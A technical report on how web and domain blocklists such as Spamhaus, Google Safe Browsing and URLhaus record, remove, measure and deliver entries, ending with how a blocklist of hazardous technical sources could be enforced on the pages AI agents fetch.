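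The scam messages behind *Gravity Falls* offer the nearest evidence, though they advertised fraud rather than relocated documents. The scammers had to send each new domain to their targets, usually within 24 hours of registering it. Some targets were members of the research team or volunteers who forwarded the messages. Wong and Hastings then used passive DNS to find related domains. Their best detector recognised fewer than one in twenty dictionary-word names from their spelling, but anyone who received a message could see the domain in it.

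An owner can instead announce a new name in a private chat group, where defenders may not see it. This protects the site from the blocklist but also hides it from most new readers. An AI agent that finds pages through a search engine is also unlikely to reach it unless its user supplies the link.

A site also can't change its name too often if its users need to find it. The joint advisory notes that criminal forums and marketplaces use fast flux to stay online. They rotate their machines but keep a name their users know, so a blocklist entry for that name continues to work.

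## Checking, correcting and removing entries

Blocklist entries can go out of date when sites are cleaned up, close or change hands, so somebody has to recheck the entries and remove those that no longer apply.

### What an entry should record

URLhaus, a public database of web addresses that spread malware, has unusually clear rules about the evidence an entry needs. According to *URLhaus API*, a guide from abuse.ch, which runs the database, contributors must log in and may submit only addresses that are currently serving a harmful file. Phishing pages, links that merely redirect and sites that have already been cleaned do not qualify. A second person can therefore check a new submission by fetching the file.

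A person or program then decides whether to list the name. According to Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*, most entries on its domain blocklist are added automatically, and a domain must match several criteria to be listed. Spamhaus doesn't reveal the criteria, presumably because criminals would work around them. It publishes a category for each entry, such as spam, phishing, malware or botnet control, and has separate categories for legitimate sites that criminals are abusing. Since February 2022, Spamhaus has listed these abused sites by host instead of by registered domain, though the change did not apply to users of its free public servers.

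The record should also show who reported the domain, what they saw and when. Spamhaus' *URLhaus data (beta release)* describes records that include the reporter's nickname, the reason for any removal and a history of when the address was added or removed and when it was online or offline. A reviewer can use that history to tell whether an entry still describes the site.

Software can recheck a malware entry by fetching the file again and scanning it. For a hazardous technical document, it can confirm only that the page is still there and the text matches a saved copy. Someone with technical knowledge has to judge whether the document still belongs on the list, so each entry needs a date for its next human review.

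### How Spamhaus, Google and URLhaus remove entries

| | Spamhaus domain blocklist | Google Safe Browsing | URLhaus domain list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody cleans the site | Entry expires when the domain stops meeting the criteria, or sooner on request | Owner asks for a review | Entry drops out once the malware is gone and 48 hours have passed since its addition |
| The site goes offline | Most entries expire once the activity stops | Owner must bring a clean site back online before asking for a review | Same as for a cleaned site |
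| Somebody buys the site | Same process as for the old owner | New owner fixes the problem and mentions the purchase in the request | Same as for a cleaned site |
| Published removal time | A few minutes after approval, up to 24 hours in some users' copies | About a day to several weeks for the review, then up to 72 hours | None for error reports |

Spamhaus mainly lets listings expire, and it can automatically relist a domain if its systems detect the same behaviour again. An owner who can't wait for expiry can request removal through a free form. If the form does not allow automatic removal, Spamhaus opens a ticket with its delisting team. The published removal times start when Spamhaus approves a request, so they do not include the wait for a decision.

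Google requires the site's owner to prove control of the site, clean it, fix the weakness that let the intruder in and explain the repairs. Google's *Request a review* gives review times of about a day for phishing, a few days for malware and up to several weeks for sites hacked to host spam. But Google's *Security issues report* gives a few days to a few weeks for all of these, including deceptive pages, so a phishing review may take longer than a day. The report may show only a sample of the affected pages, and requesting a review before fixing all of them can prolong the warning.

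Some owners clean a site just long enough to pass the review. If a site repeatedly switches between compliant and harmful behaviour, Google refuses further review requests for 30 days. According to Search Engine Journal, this rule does not apply to repeatedly hacked sites.

URLhaus has the weakest appeal process of the three. abuse.ch's *URLhaus Database* forwards each error report to the contributor who submitted the address, and that person decides what to do. According to the form, removal requests will go unanswered. The weak process matters less because entries leave the domain list without an appeal, but if an owner removes the malware three hours after the listing, the domain still stays on the list for another 45 hours.

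How long a cleaned site stays blocked also depends on which URLhaus file a defender uses. The domain list covers active addresses and those added in the past 48 hours. The rules for intrusion detection systems go back ten days, and the full database file goes back 90 days. abuse.ch's *URLhaus Feeds* describes other files, intended for network operators and registries, that include offline addresses and carry a warning not to use them for blocking.

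URLhaus leaves the million most popular domains out of its domain list to reduce errors. This rule is sensible for malware but would not suit a list of technical sources, because it would probably exempt many universities, code repositories and document archives.

### Noticing a new owner

None of these processes requires the list operator to notice that a domain has changed hands. Network operators discussed the same problem for blocks of network addresses on the NANOG mailing list (2017). One suggested that a sale should clear an address block's record on every list. Another asked how Spamhaus, or any other list operator, would find out about the sale.

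Registration records can help an operator find domain entries that may be out of date. If a domain's creation date is later than the date of its blocklist entry, the old registration lapsed and somebody registered the name again. For instance, the entry for parcel-fee.example dates from April, but the record shows a creation date in the following June, when the courier firm bought the name. At the lookup rate Sommese and colleagues achieved, an operator could check 10,000 names in just over three hours.

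A mismatch is a reason to look at the site rather than delete the entry automatically, because the new owner may have bought the name to restore the old content. The check also misses private sales. A sudden change in the site's text or name servers is a better sign of those.

### Removal does not mean a site is safe

Spamhaus' *Changelog* (2026) describes feeds, introduced in August 2026, that list entries withdrawn from URLhaus and two related databases. Users need such feeds to delete their own copies of those entries. According to the changelog, a withdrawal does not mean that an address was harmless or is safe now. In ThreatFox, a database of malware indicators, the same code marks both entries that expired and entries that were wrong.

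An operator should distinguish entries that expired because the site went offline from entries that were errors. If the site went offline, the old evidence becomes relevant again when it returns. If the entry was an error, the record should stop anyone from adding it again on the same evidence. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* describes a 2026 system that marks dropped entries as inactive instead of deleting them, so other software can tell current listings from past ones. This would suit technical sites, which may disappear for months while their owners change hosts.

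A correction may also fail to reach lists that copied the entry. VirusTotal's *False Positive Contacts* tells owners to appeal to each security company that flagged their site, because VirusTotal does not change the companies' verdicts. VirusTotal also stores some results, so an address can still look malicious there after the company that flagged it has cleared it.

### Lists that don't explain their entries

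Owners can hardly contest an entry without knowing the reason for it. In August 2025, a maintainer of the mail server for a network operators' discussion list wrote to the NANOG mailing list (2025) that Spamhaus had given little information about why it had listed the server. Another member replied that Spamhaus usually resolves such cases quickly.

In *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?*, Plonka, Palacio and Perouli (2025) examined what free blocklists would do on a network serving hundreds of research and educational institutions. They compared three lists meant to cover only threats with 890 million DNS responses from 19 to 25 June 2025. The lists were OTX, a phishing and scam list from a security company; TIF, a broad list by a maintainer known as HaGeZi; and a malware list from a university in Toulouse.

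Only 665 names appeared in all three lists. Of the 1.79 million different names users looked up, 27 matched OTX, 2,907 matched TIF and 236 matched the Toulouse list. Altogether, 3,140 names matched at least one list, and 99% of those matched only one. A network that switched from one of these lists to another would therefore block almost entirely different sites.

The lists dated from 13 or 15 June, so they were between four and twelve days old when users made the lookups. The test therefore left out any phishing domain added to the lists later. The counts also do not show how many of the matching names were harmful.

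Plonka and colleagues complain that free lists and commercial services rarely make it easy to find out why a name is listed. Maintainers also disagree about what counts as a threat. One kept blocking a frequently visited domain while another made sure it stayed unblocked. An outsider cannot tell which was right without a recorded reason.

ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee addressed part of this problem in *SAC127*, its May 2025 report on DNS blocking. Aaron (2026) sets out the report's advice in a presentation also titled *SAC127*. Anyone who blocks domains should first determine whether blocking will achieve their purpose. They should have a clear policy on what they block and how, with defined procedures for decisions and reviews. They should choose a method that limits harm to unrelated sites and should not affect networks or users outside their control.

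The committee also recommends that resolvers return a specific error code when they block a name. Without one, users and the site's owner may look for a fault that isn't there. The advice does not require operators to publish their lists, and Aaron says that publishing them may be impractical. Plonka and colleagues point out that the advice also does not address what evidence should support an entry. For a list of technical sources, publishing the reasons could direct people to the material, but the operator can still record them for internal reviewers and tell an affected owner which page caused the block.

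### How little lists overlap

Researchers have found little overlap between lists since at least 2015. In *Data Driven Threat Intelligence*, Pinto (2015) reported that 96% to 97% of domain entries appeared on only one of the lists he compared. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) compared 47 feeds of network addresses and eight feeds of malware file codes. Most shared few entries, and an analysis of data from two years apart gave much the same result.

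Expensive commercial feeds also had gaps and delays. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the feeds of two leading vendors in a market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Even for 22 attacker groups that both vendors said they tracked, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the entries appeared in both feeds. Shared entries reached the second feed about a month after the first, on average. In interviews, customers seemed less worried about gaps than about how much of their analysts' time a feed took.

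Later measurements are more mixed. Bouwman and Le Pochat, in *Helping hands*, studied a large volunteer community that shared threat data during the COVID-19 pandemic. When the community added domains to its blocklist, existing abuse detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The higher overlap partly reflects the method, since a list will share more names with many other sources combined than with any one of them. The 25.1% figure suggests that a specialised group can find sites that general lists miss, which is encouraging for a specialised technical list.

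*TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects threat reports from social media. The paper found that 95.4% of 4,914 domains and web addresses were absent from PhishTank, a public phishing list, and that 99.6% of a smaller set of 787 were absent from URLhaus. Some of these may have been harmless or outside the lists' scope, so the figures do not directly measure what the lists missed. When PhishTank had the same entry, TIBlender had found it first only 31.3% of the time.

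A small overlap between feeds suggests that each covers only a small part of the total, provided that the entries are correct. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) instead takes the 2.5% to 4.0% overlap as a sign that paid feeds add little coverage. But if two feeds share only 4% of their entries, buying the second adds almost entirely new ones.

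### Estimating what a list misses

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count the marked ones. The same calculation can estimate how many harmful sites two blocklists have both missed.

Suppose list A has 400 names, list B has 300, and 60 names are on both. List B has found 60 of A's 400 names, or 15%. If the lists are independent, B should also have found about 15% of all harmful sites. Its 300 names are then 15% of the total:

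estimated total = (400 × 300) / 60 = 2,000

Together the lists hold 400 + 300 − 60 = 640 different names, so they miss about 1,360 sites, or 68%. The usual formula for uncertainty due to chance alone gives a range of roughly 1,600 to 2,400 for the total number of sites.

The larger problem is that lists are seldom independent. Li and colleagues used one commercial service that combined data from more than a hundred other sources, and they had to remove duplicate feeds before comparing the rest. If lists A and B both copy from a third list, they will share more names than independent searches would produce. If they share 150 names instead of 60, the formula gives a total of only 800, and the two lists, with 550 distinct names between them, seem to miss 31%. If the true total is still 2,000, they miss about 73%.

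The estimate is also too low if some sites are hard for everyone to find, such as pages that no search engine includes. It is too high if the lists specialise in different threats and so share few names. Harmless names on either list can also inflate it.

In the lookups that Plonka and colleagues studied, TIF matched 2,907 names, the Toulouse list matched 236, and 27 names matched both, which gives an estimated total of about 25,400. OTX and the Toulouse list had no matches in common, so the formula requires dividing by zero. The method doesn't work for these lists because they define threats too differently.

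This method suits a narrow technical subject better, if everyone uses the same written definition. Two teams could search without sharing leads, then compare their results. They should use different search engines and languages where possible, because teams that type the same English words into the same search engine will mostly find and miss the same sites. Even then, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

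### Measures an overseer should ask for

Anyone overseeing a blocklist, such as a manager or an outside auditor, needs a few figures to judge whether it is well maintained. However, an operator can make each figure look good without improving the list.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Time from first harmful use to listing | Leaves out every site that the operator never found |
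| Share of known cases covered | Percentage of a separate test set that the list blocks | Looks too high if the test set and the list come from the same reports |
| False blocks | Percentage of a random sample of entries that reviewers judge wrong, plus the number of visits those entries blocked | Looks too low if the operator counts only complaints |
| Age of the oldest unchecked entry | Time since anyone last reviewed the most neglected entry | Improves if the operator deletes old entries unread, or counts a server's response as a review |
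| Time to correct an error | Time from the first complaint until enforcement points stop blocking the site | Leaves out errors that nobody reported and appeals that the operator wrongly refused |

The average detection delay can rise when a list's coverage improves. Suppose an operator finds ten sites after one day each and misses thirty others, so the average delay for detected sites is one day. If a better search then finds the other thirty after 100 days each, the average rises to about 75 days, even though the list covers four times as many sites. An overseer should therefore look at delay and coverage together.

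Bouwman and colleagues point out that nobody has a complete record of what is malicious, so coverage is hard to measure. The best substitute is to test the list on cases that the operator has not seen, collected by people who do not contribute to the list. The list will look better if the test set contains only old, well-known sites than if it includes recent or obscure copies.

Reviewers can estimate the rate of false blocks by checking a random sample of entries. If they find no errors among 300, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, which could still mean up to 10,000 wrong entries on a list of a million. The number of blocked visits also matters, because one mistaken entry for a university domain may affect more people than a thousand mistaken ones for abandoned sites. Checking a list only against popular websites is a much weaker test, and a list that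 exempts the top million domains, as URLhaus does, will pass it automatically.

Users' copies of a blocklist and browser warnings can lag a day or more behind the operator's decision to correct an error. An overseer should therefore ask for the time until users can open the page again, which is usually longer than the time until somebody edits the list.

The age of the oldest unchecked entry matters more on a list of long-lived technical sources than on a phishing list, where most entries expire quickly. The list of technical sources is probably short enough for reviewers to check every entry on a schedule instead of sampling. They should open the page each time and record whether its content still meets the definition, since a university may have replaced the document years ago while keeping the same address.

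## Delivering updates to the point where pages are fetched

A new or corrected entry has no effect until it reaches the system that enforces the blocklist. Google, Spamhaus and abuse.ch deliver entries by different methods, with delays ranging from about a second to an hour. Fresher data requires more traffic, which costs money, and all three limit free use in some way.

### How Google's stored list works

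Google Safe Browsing is the service behind the warnings about dangerous sites in Chrome, Firefox and other browsers. Until March 2024, Chrome's standard mode compared each address with a list stored on the user's device. Google still offers this method to other software. Google's *URLs and Hashing* and Google's *Local List Mode* set out the steps:

1. The browser puts the address into a standard form, for instance by changing capital letters in the host name to small ones.
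2. It makes up to 30 versions of the address by leaving off parts of the host name and the path. For files.archive.example/papers/guide.html there are six, and the shortest is archive.example/. One entry can therefore cover a page, a folder or a whole domain.
3. It runs each version through SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a 32-byte hash. The first four bytes are the hash prefix.
4. It looks for each prefix in the stored list. If none is there, the page opens and Google learns nothing about the visit.
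5. If a prefix matches, the browser sends it to Google, which returns every full hash on its list that starts with those four bytes. The browser warns the user only if one of them equals a full hash from step 3.

The last step is necessary because unrelated addresses can share a prefix. Suppose the stored list has one million prefixes. Four bytes can take 2^32 values, so the chance that an unlisted text matches by accident is:

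1,000,000 / 4,294,967,296 = about 1 in 4,300

That chance applies to each version of an address, so it rises to about 1 in 700 for a page with six versions and about 1 in 140 for one with 30. If the browser relied on prefixes alone, someone who opened 100 six-version pages a day would see a false warning about once a week. The full check removes these errors because an accidental match on all 32 bytes is extremely unlikely.

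Short prefixes also keep the list small. A million of them take 4 megabytes, compared with 32 for full hashes. According to Google's *Local Database*, Google shrinks the download further by sorting the prefixes and sending only the gaps between them, which would bring a million prefixes down to about 1.7 megabytes.

For later updates, Google sends only the positions of entries to delete and the new entries to add. The browser then checks its updated list against a checksum, a short code computed from the whole list, and downloads the full list again if they don't match. Each reply also sets the minimum wait before the next request, which lets Google control the load on its servers.

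### Google's move to real-time checks

Chrome refreshed its stored list every 30 to 60 minutes, too slowly for sites that last less than ten minutes. Google gave this as one reason for changing the system in March 2024. Another was that the list had grown too large for some devices to store and update. The ten-minute figure may have been old by then, because Google's *Migration From V4*, a guide for developers who use the previous version, says that 60% of attacking sites lived less than ten minutes "as of 2021".

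Google's *Real Time Mode* describes the new system, in which the device also stores the Global Cache, a list of sites that are probably harmless. If an address is not on the list, the browser sends its hash prefixes to Google and compares the full hashes that come back. The browser therefore checks unfamiliar addresses with Google by default, whereas the old system let them through unless a stored prefix matched.

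For addresses in the Global Cache, the browser does only the older check against its stored list. If the cache covers a whole university or code repository, the browser will not block a new harmful page there until the next refresh. Skipping the newer check to save work is reasonable for phishing, but not for a list of technical sources, many of which are on such sites.

Sending Google a query about every unfamiliar site could reveal much of a user's browsing. Chrome therefore encrypts the prefixes so that only Google can read them, and sends them through a relay run by Fastly, a content delivery company. Fastly sees the user's IP address but does not pass it on to Google. The protection depends on the two companies not combining their records.

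Google expected the change to block 25% more phishing attempts. The migration guide attributes 25% to 30% of missed phishing protection to out-of-date lists. Together, these figures imply that the old system blocked slightly more than half of phishing attempts. If it blocked 52 in every 100, fresh data would stop about 27% of the 48 it missed, or 13, which is a quarter of 52. The other 35 would still get through, presumably mostly because Google had not found the page yet. This is only a consistency check, because the two figures may describe different years and browsers.

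Google does not seem to have published a measured result for the change. Ackerman and Li (2025) come closest, stating in *Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection* that users of Chrome's optional Enhanced mode are twice as safe from phishing and scams as those in Standard mode, but they don't define "twice as safe". Standard mode already had real-time checks by then, so the difference probably comes from Enhanced mode's ability to assess pages that are not on any list.

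The current version of the interface is v5. Google's *Overview* says software can use it with a stored list, with real-time checks, or with real-time checks and no storage. Developers can also send whole addresses, which is simpler but shows Google every page they check. Mozilla moved Firefox to v5 in version 147, released on 13 January 2026 (Brinkmann, 2026). Firefox uses the stored-list mode, so its users still have to wait for the next list refresh.

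When Google's servers are unreachable, a browser that follows the published procedure in either mode opens even listed pages, unless it still has a recent answer in memory. If a real-time query fails, the browser falls back on its stored list. If a stored prefix matches and the second query fails too, the procedure treats the page as safe. An outage of the relay alone is less serious, because Chrome goes back to its stored list.

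### Spamhaus's live queries

Spamhaus delivers its domain blocklist through DNS. To check a domain, a mail filter adds the name of Spamhaus's list to the end and looks up the result like any other host name. If the domain is not listed, the reply is that no such name exists. If it is listed, the reply is a code in the form of an IP address. According to Spamhaus, 127.0.1.2 means spam, 127.0.1.4 phishing and 127.0.1.5 malware. A query for any host under a listed domain returns the same code as the domain.

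How soon a new entry reaches a filter depends on which servers the filter queries. Spamhaus's *DNSBL Access Comparison Table* lists update times of one to 15 minutes for the free public servers, depending on the list, and "real time" for its Data Query Service, which has free and paid versions. In its instructions for a mail filter, Spamhaus says the public servers are only one minute behind, but argues that even a minute matters against spammers who send everything in one short burst.

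Caching adds to the delay. A resolver may reuse an answer from the free public servers for 60 seconds, so a change can take up to about 16 minutes in total to reach their users. It may reuse an answer from the Data Query Service for only one second, which means Spamhaus has to handle more queries. If mail involving a popular domain arrives constantly, a resolver that caches each answer for 60 seconds sends at most 1,440 queries a day about that domain. With a one-second limit, it can send up to 86,400.

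### Response policy zones

With a response policy zone (RPZ), the subscriber's resolver receives the whole list, stores it as a set of rules, and applies them to each name a user looks up. The list operator never sees these lookups, but the subscriber has to run the resolver. Spamhaus recommends a dedicated machine with eight processor cores and eight gigabytes of memory for its own feeds.

After the first full copy, the resolver receives only the changes. Spamhaus' *BIND DNS Configuration*, a guide to a widely used resolver program, requires subscribers to turn on these incremental transfers. DomainTools sends resolvers a short notice whenever its feed of newly observed domains changes, and the update follows within seconds. If the subscriber's firewall drops the notices, the resolver checks for changes only every ten minutes. Nothing visibly breaks, but the data is minutes rather than seconds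 old.

Like any block at the resolver, a policy zone cannot apply the page-level entries that suit a hazardous document on a university site.

### URLhaus's downloads

abuse.ch publishes URLhaus's malware addresses as complete files. It regenerates most of these files, including the policy zone, the database files and the rules for intrusion detection systems, every five minutes and asks users not to download them more often. It updates its signatures for ClamAV, a free virus scanner that many mail servers run, every minute and advises users to fetch them just as often. One version for threat-sharing software is generated only once a day, at midnight.

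If a file changes every five minutes and a defender downloads it every five minutes, a new entry takes about five minutes to arrive on average and ten at most. The ClamAV signatures take about one minute and at most two. These delays apply only to direct downloads from abuse.ch. A copy that a third party rebuilds twice a day adds six hours on average.

Abuse.ch warns against using the feeds meant for network owners and registries to block traffic. These feeds are easy to mistake for blocklists because each covers a single network, country or domain ending.

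Spamhaus adds URLhaus entries to the feed of withdrawn entries about a minute after they are withdrawn, but no notice goes out if abuse.ch later restores one. The restored entry keeps its original date, so a program that requests only recent additions misses it. Downloading the full set from time to time fixes this.

abuse.ch has tightened access to its platforms. Its *Community First* (2024) blamed a small number of heavy users for making them unresponsive and announced that everyone would have to log in from 30 June 2025. Under its *Terms of Use* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, not-for-profit use of URLhaus is free within volume limits, while commercial users may need a paid subscription through Spamhaus. A company that contributes enough good data can apply for free access, but only after six months as a paying subscriber.

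The terms also forbid anyone to use the data to "customise, train, or otherwise improve" an AI model or product without Spamhaus's written consent. Filtering the pages an agent opens could count as improving an AI product, even though it isn't training, so a developer should ask Spamhaus first. Paying customers can get the data faster. Spamhaus' *abuse.ch Real Time Feeds* lists a websocket, a connection that stays open so new entries arrive without a separate request for each. Spamhaus' *abuse.ch Real-Time Feeds* offers a 30-day free trial.

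### Who pays for freshness

| System | What reaches the enforcement point | Delay after listing | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Browsing, stored list | Hash prefixes, plus full hashes after a match | Up to an hour in Chrome before 2024 | The user's device stores the list, and Google sends changes |
| Safe Browsing, real-time | Full hashes for the prefixes in a query | Close to none | Google and the relay handle each query, and the user waits for the answer |
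| Spamhaus, free public servers | A code for one domain | 1 to 16 minutes | Spamhaus, which limits the number of queries |
| Spamhaus, Data Query Service | A code for one domain | About a second | Spamhaus and its commercial subscribers |
| Response policy zone | A copy of the list, then changes | Seconds with notices, up to ten minutes without (DomainTools) | The subscriber runs the resolver |
| URLhaus files | A complete file each time | Up to 2 or 10 minutes | abuse.ch supplies the downloads, and heavy or commercial users may pay |

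Operators restrict free access because every extra refresh uses their resources. Spamhaus refuses queries sent to its free servers through public resolvers because it cannot tell how many each user is making. Google restricts Safe Browsing to non-commercial use. Its description of the interface, which the software project Deno reproduces, directs commercial developers to a separate service called Web Risk. Web Risk builds its hashes the same way, according to Google Cloud's *Hashing URLs*, so software written for one service should need few changes to work with the other.

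A small list of technical sources would avoid most of these problems. Ten thousand full hashes take only 320 kilobytes, so an operator could send the complete list to every enforcement point each minute if necessary.

### How delivery fails and what the logs show

When an update isn't delivered, pages usually still open as normal, so users have nothing to report. The logs will show signs of the failure if the enforcement point records every check and the list version it used.

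The mildest failure is a stale cache, where a device or resolver reuses an answer it stored before the domain was listed. In the logs, visits to the domain continue after the listing time and then stop within one time-to-live. Visits that continue for days have another cause. DomainTools' *Threat Feeds via Response Policy Zone (RPZ)* notes that when a policy zone blocks a domain, the resolver's answer includes an administrative record from the zone. The serial number in that record shows which version of the list the resolver applied.

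A broken download is more serious because it can last for months. When abuse.ch made logins mandatory, any script without a key presumably started receiving an error instead of a file. A well-written script keeps its last good copy when a download fails, so the filter continues to run on old data. A crashed script can also leave behind a lock file that makes every later run exit immediately without a message. A checksum does not help in these cases because it can only detect damage in an update that arrives.

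The clearest sign of a failed update feed is that the time of the last successful update stops advancing. On a phishing list, the number of blocked visits also falls over the following weeks as criminals abandon the listed domains, which a manager could mistake for good news. On a list of long-lived technical sources, the number does not fall this way, because the old entries still block visits and only the newest ones are missing. An operator can detect the failure by adding a harmless test name to each release and having every enforcement point try to open it.

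Mail software can also misread error codes. Spamhaus's servers return these codes when a query contains a typing error, comes through a public resolver or exceeds the limit. Spamhaus's *Using our public mirrors?* (2021) warns that a mail system that does not recognise them may treat every domain as listed, or none. To test for both errors, an administrator can query a domain that Spamhaus keeps permanently listed and then example.com, which it promises never to list.

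Resolver-based blocking has no effect when software bypasses the resolver. A browser may send its lookups to an outside encrypted DNS service, or a program may connect directly to an IP address. Neither appears in the resolver's log, so an administrator has to compare that log with the firewall's or web proxy's log and look for connections with no matching lookup. A test setting left on by mistake also prevents blocking. The resolver program in Spamhaus's guide has a mode that logs matches but lets them through, so a log entry does not prove that the resolver blocked anything.

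Redirects get past any filter that checks only the first address. A shortened link or an old page on a respectable site can send the visitor to a listed domain, and the log then contains a check for the first address but none for the page that opened. The filter has to check the destination itself. Choosing a different list does not solve the problem, since URLhaus doesn't accept addresses that merely redirect. Spamhaus has a code for link shorteners that criminals abuse, and advises the shortening services to check each destination when someone creates a link and again a day or a week later. Resolver-based blocking handles redirects better, because each new host name in the chain needs its own lookup.

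### Agents that fetch pages from the developer's servers

For many AI agents, the developer's servers, rather than the user's device, fetch web pages and pass the text to the model. These requests can all go through one gateway that checks each address against a central blocklist before connecting. If a site redirects the request, the gateway checks the new address before following it. When the agent uses a full browser on the server, the gateway should also handle the browser's own traffic, since a script on a page can load another page without an HTTP redirect.

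Suppose an analyst adds archive.example to the list at 10:00:00, and the central service sends the change to every gateway within two seconds. At 10:00:05 an agent opens a shortened link. The gateway allows the request to the link shortener, reads the redirect to archive.example and blocks it. A browser that refreshes its stored list every half hour might still open the same page until 10:30. If the entry was a mistake, removing it makes the site available to all agents again within seconds.

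The gateway must finish its check before any text reaches the model. In 2024 Google was preparing to let Chrome load a page while the real-time check was still running. This is acceptable for phishing because people usually need a few seconds to type a password, so a late warning can still stop them. With a hazardous document, the text itself is harmful, so a warning is too late once the model has read it.

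The order of events inside a browser can be hard to control. Gal, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, recorded network traffic during 203 Chrome visits to popular sites. In 79% of them, the connection to Safe Browsing closed before the final DNS answer arrived. The median gap was 68 milliseconds in one group of sites and 79 milliseconds in the other, and the longest was about 2.5 seconds. An attacker who can tamper with DNS might use that gap to redirect the domain after the check.

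Gal and colleagues do not claim that the attack works. They could not see Chrome's decision in the encrypted traffic, so they inferred it from the closing of the connection. The sites were also popular, and Chrome would probably find them in its Global Cache, so some of these connections may have served another purpose, such as downloading the list. A gateway can avoid the problem anyway by resolving the name once, checking it, and connecting to the IP address it received.

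A developer also has to decide what happens when the central service fails. Google's stored-list procedure lets the page open, which makes sense for a browser that people rely on for many tasks. Refusing a page is less disruptive for an agent, but if every gateway refused every page during an outage, all browsing would stop. A reasonable compromise is for each gateway to keep the last good copy of the blocklist and stop fetching pages only when that copy is older than some limit, such as a day.

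Even a perfect gateway controls only new requests. The developer's systems may have saved a copy of a page before its domain was blocked, or a search tool may return long extracts from the page without opening the site. When a domain is added to the blocklist, the developer's systems should therefore also delete saved copies of its pages and filter them out of search results.

Long-lived technical content gains little from faster blocklist updates. The stronger reasons for a central check are that it can apply page-level entries, follow redirects, correct mistakes everywhere at once and produce a single log.

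### Agents in a user's browser or on a customer's machine

Other agents run in the user's browser or as software on a customer's computers, so the developer does not control the machine that fetches the page. A customer may keep an old version of the software for months, block its updates at the firewall or use a different DNS resolver. The developer may also be unable to see redirects, and the logs may never leave the customer's network.

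Sending the list to these machines also lets anyone with the software examine it, which is a drawback when the list names hazardous sources. Hashing the entries offers little protection, because an outsider can hash every known domain name and look for matches. With 300 million names, only about 7% of four-byte prefixes would match an unrelated name by chance, so most matches would be real entries. Full hashes would remove even that uncertainty. Entries for single pages are harder to guess, but a public web index would reveal many of them.

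It is safer to keep the list on the developer's server and have the agent query it before opening each page. Each query adds a network round trip, but new entries take effect at once. The queries also reveal to the developer which pages the user's agent visits, unless the developer adopts something like Google's combination of hash prefixes and an independent relay. Where possible, the server should answer only yes or no, because returning full hashes, as Google does, would let a patient user collect the list piece by piece.

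Even when the browser runs on the user's machine, the model usually runs on the developer's servers, so the agent has to send the page's text there. The developer can then check the address a second time and discard the text if the page is listed. Modified software could report a false address, so it would also help to compare the text with known documents. When the model runs on the customer's machine, the developer cannot make this second check, and blocking depends on software that the customer can change.

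## Staffing the list and sharing the work

Software can deliver a new entry to every enforcement point within seconds, but people still have to find the site, decide whether it belongs on the list and respond if its owner objects. Few operators publish how many people do this work. The known cases range from one founder helped by volunteers to a non-profit whose analysts assess every report.

### URLhaus's volunteers

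abuse.ch launched URLhaus, its database of malware addresses, at the end of March 2018. Reviewing the first ten months, abuse.ch (2019) reported that 265 security researchers had together submitted about 300 malware sites a day, or little more than one each. URLhaus sent reports to the hosting companies, which took almost 100,000 sites offline.

The sites still stayed up for an average of eight days and ten hours. Among the networks hosting the most malware, an Italian company reacted within 22 hours on average, while a large Chinese network took more than seven weeks. Extra volunteers would not have shortened these delays, which began only after someone reported a site.

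The eight-day average is probably too low. If 300 sites arrive each day and stay up 8.4 days on average, about 2,500 should be online at any moment, but abuse.ch counted 4,000 to 5,000. An average of 13 to 17 days would fit that count. The published figure may cover only sites that a host had already removed, which would leave out the slowest removals.

URLhaus now marks some contributors as trusted reporters, including abuse.ch's own account, which had shared 77,293 addresses by January 2026, according to URLhaus' *User abuse_ch*. In July 2026, abuse.ch (2026) added badges, submission streaks and a leaderboard of the ten people who had submitted the most in the past 30 days. Rewarding people for the number of submissions works fairly well for malware, because software can check each file, but on a list that depends on judgement it would encourage people to submit doubtful sites.

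### How abuse.ch came to need a licence

For most of its history, abuse.ch depended on one Swiss researcher, Roman Hüssy. He appealed for money in October 2020, after which more than 20 organisations promised funding and the project moved to a university in Bern (abuse.ch, 2021). That arrangement lasted little more than a year before Hüssy continued the platform as a company (Bern University of Applied Sciences, 2022). In the same month, Spamhaus Technology became the main licensee of its data. Hüssy explained that he could no longer maintain a project of that size in his spare time (abuse.ch, 2022).

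By July 2025 the platforms had more than 15,000 users and received millions of automated queries a day. abuse.ch (2025) admitted that it had regular outages and that Hüssy still had a day job. Other companies had been building commercial products on the free data while he looked for sponsors. Spamhaus had by then contributed thousands of working hours and hundreds of thousands of dollars. Subscriptions from commercial users are meant to cover such costs in future.

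Paying customers also get false positives handled faster than developers on the free version do. The larger risk was that one person's illness or change of job could have stopped a list that thousands of networks relied on for years. Keeping entries for a decade requires funding salaries for about as long.

### Spamhaus's researchers

Spamhaus consists of the Spamhaus Project, a non-profit now based in Andorra, and Spamhaus Technology, a London company that delivers the data to customers. Spamhaus Technology's *About Us* describes detection engineers, who use machine learning and other methods to find malicious behaviour, and threat hunters, who track and dissect malware. It gives no headcount for either group.

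Outside sources give rough figures for Spamhaus's size. ICANNWiki's *The Spamhaus Project* lists 38 employees for the non-profit in 2021. Endole's *Spamhaus Technology Limited*, an entry on a company-data site, lists 18 employees and a turnover of £11.1 million for the year to June 2024. Together that makes 56 employees, but the two counts are from different years and may include some people twice.

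Even so, it shows how little of the work people can do by hand. In *Between input and output*, Arnold (2024), one of the investigators, puts the daily load at 3 million domains and 7.5 million IP addresses. If all 56 people did nothing but review domains, each would have to judge almost two a second throughout an eight-hour shift.

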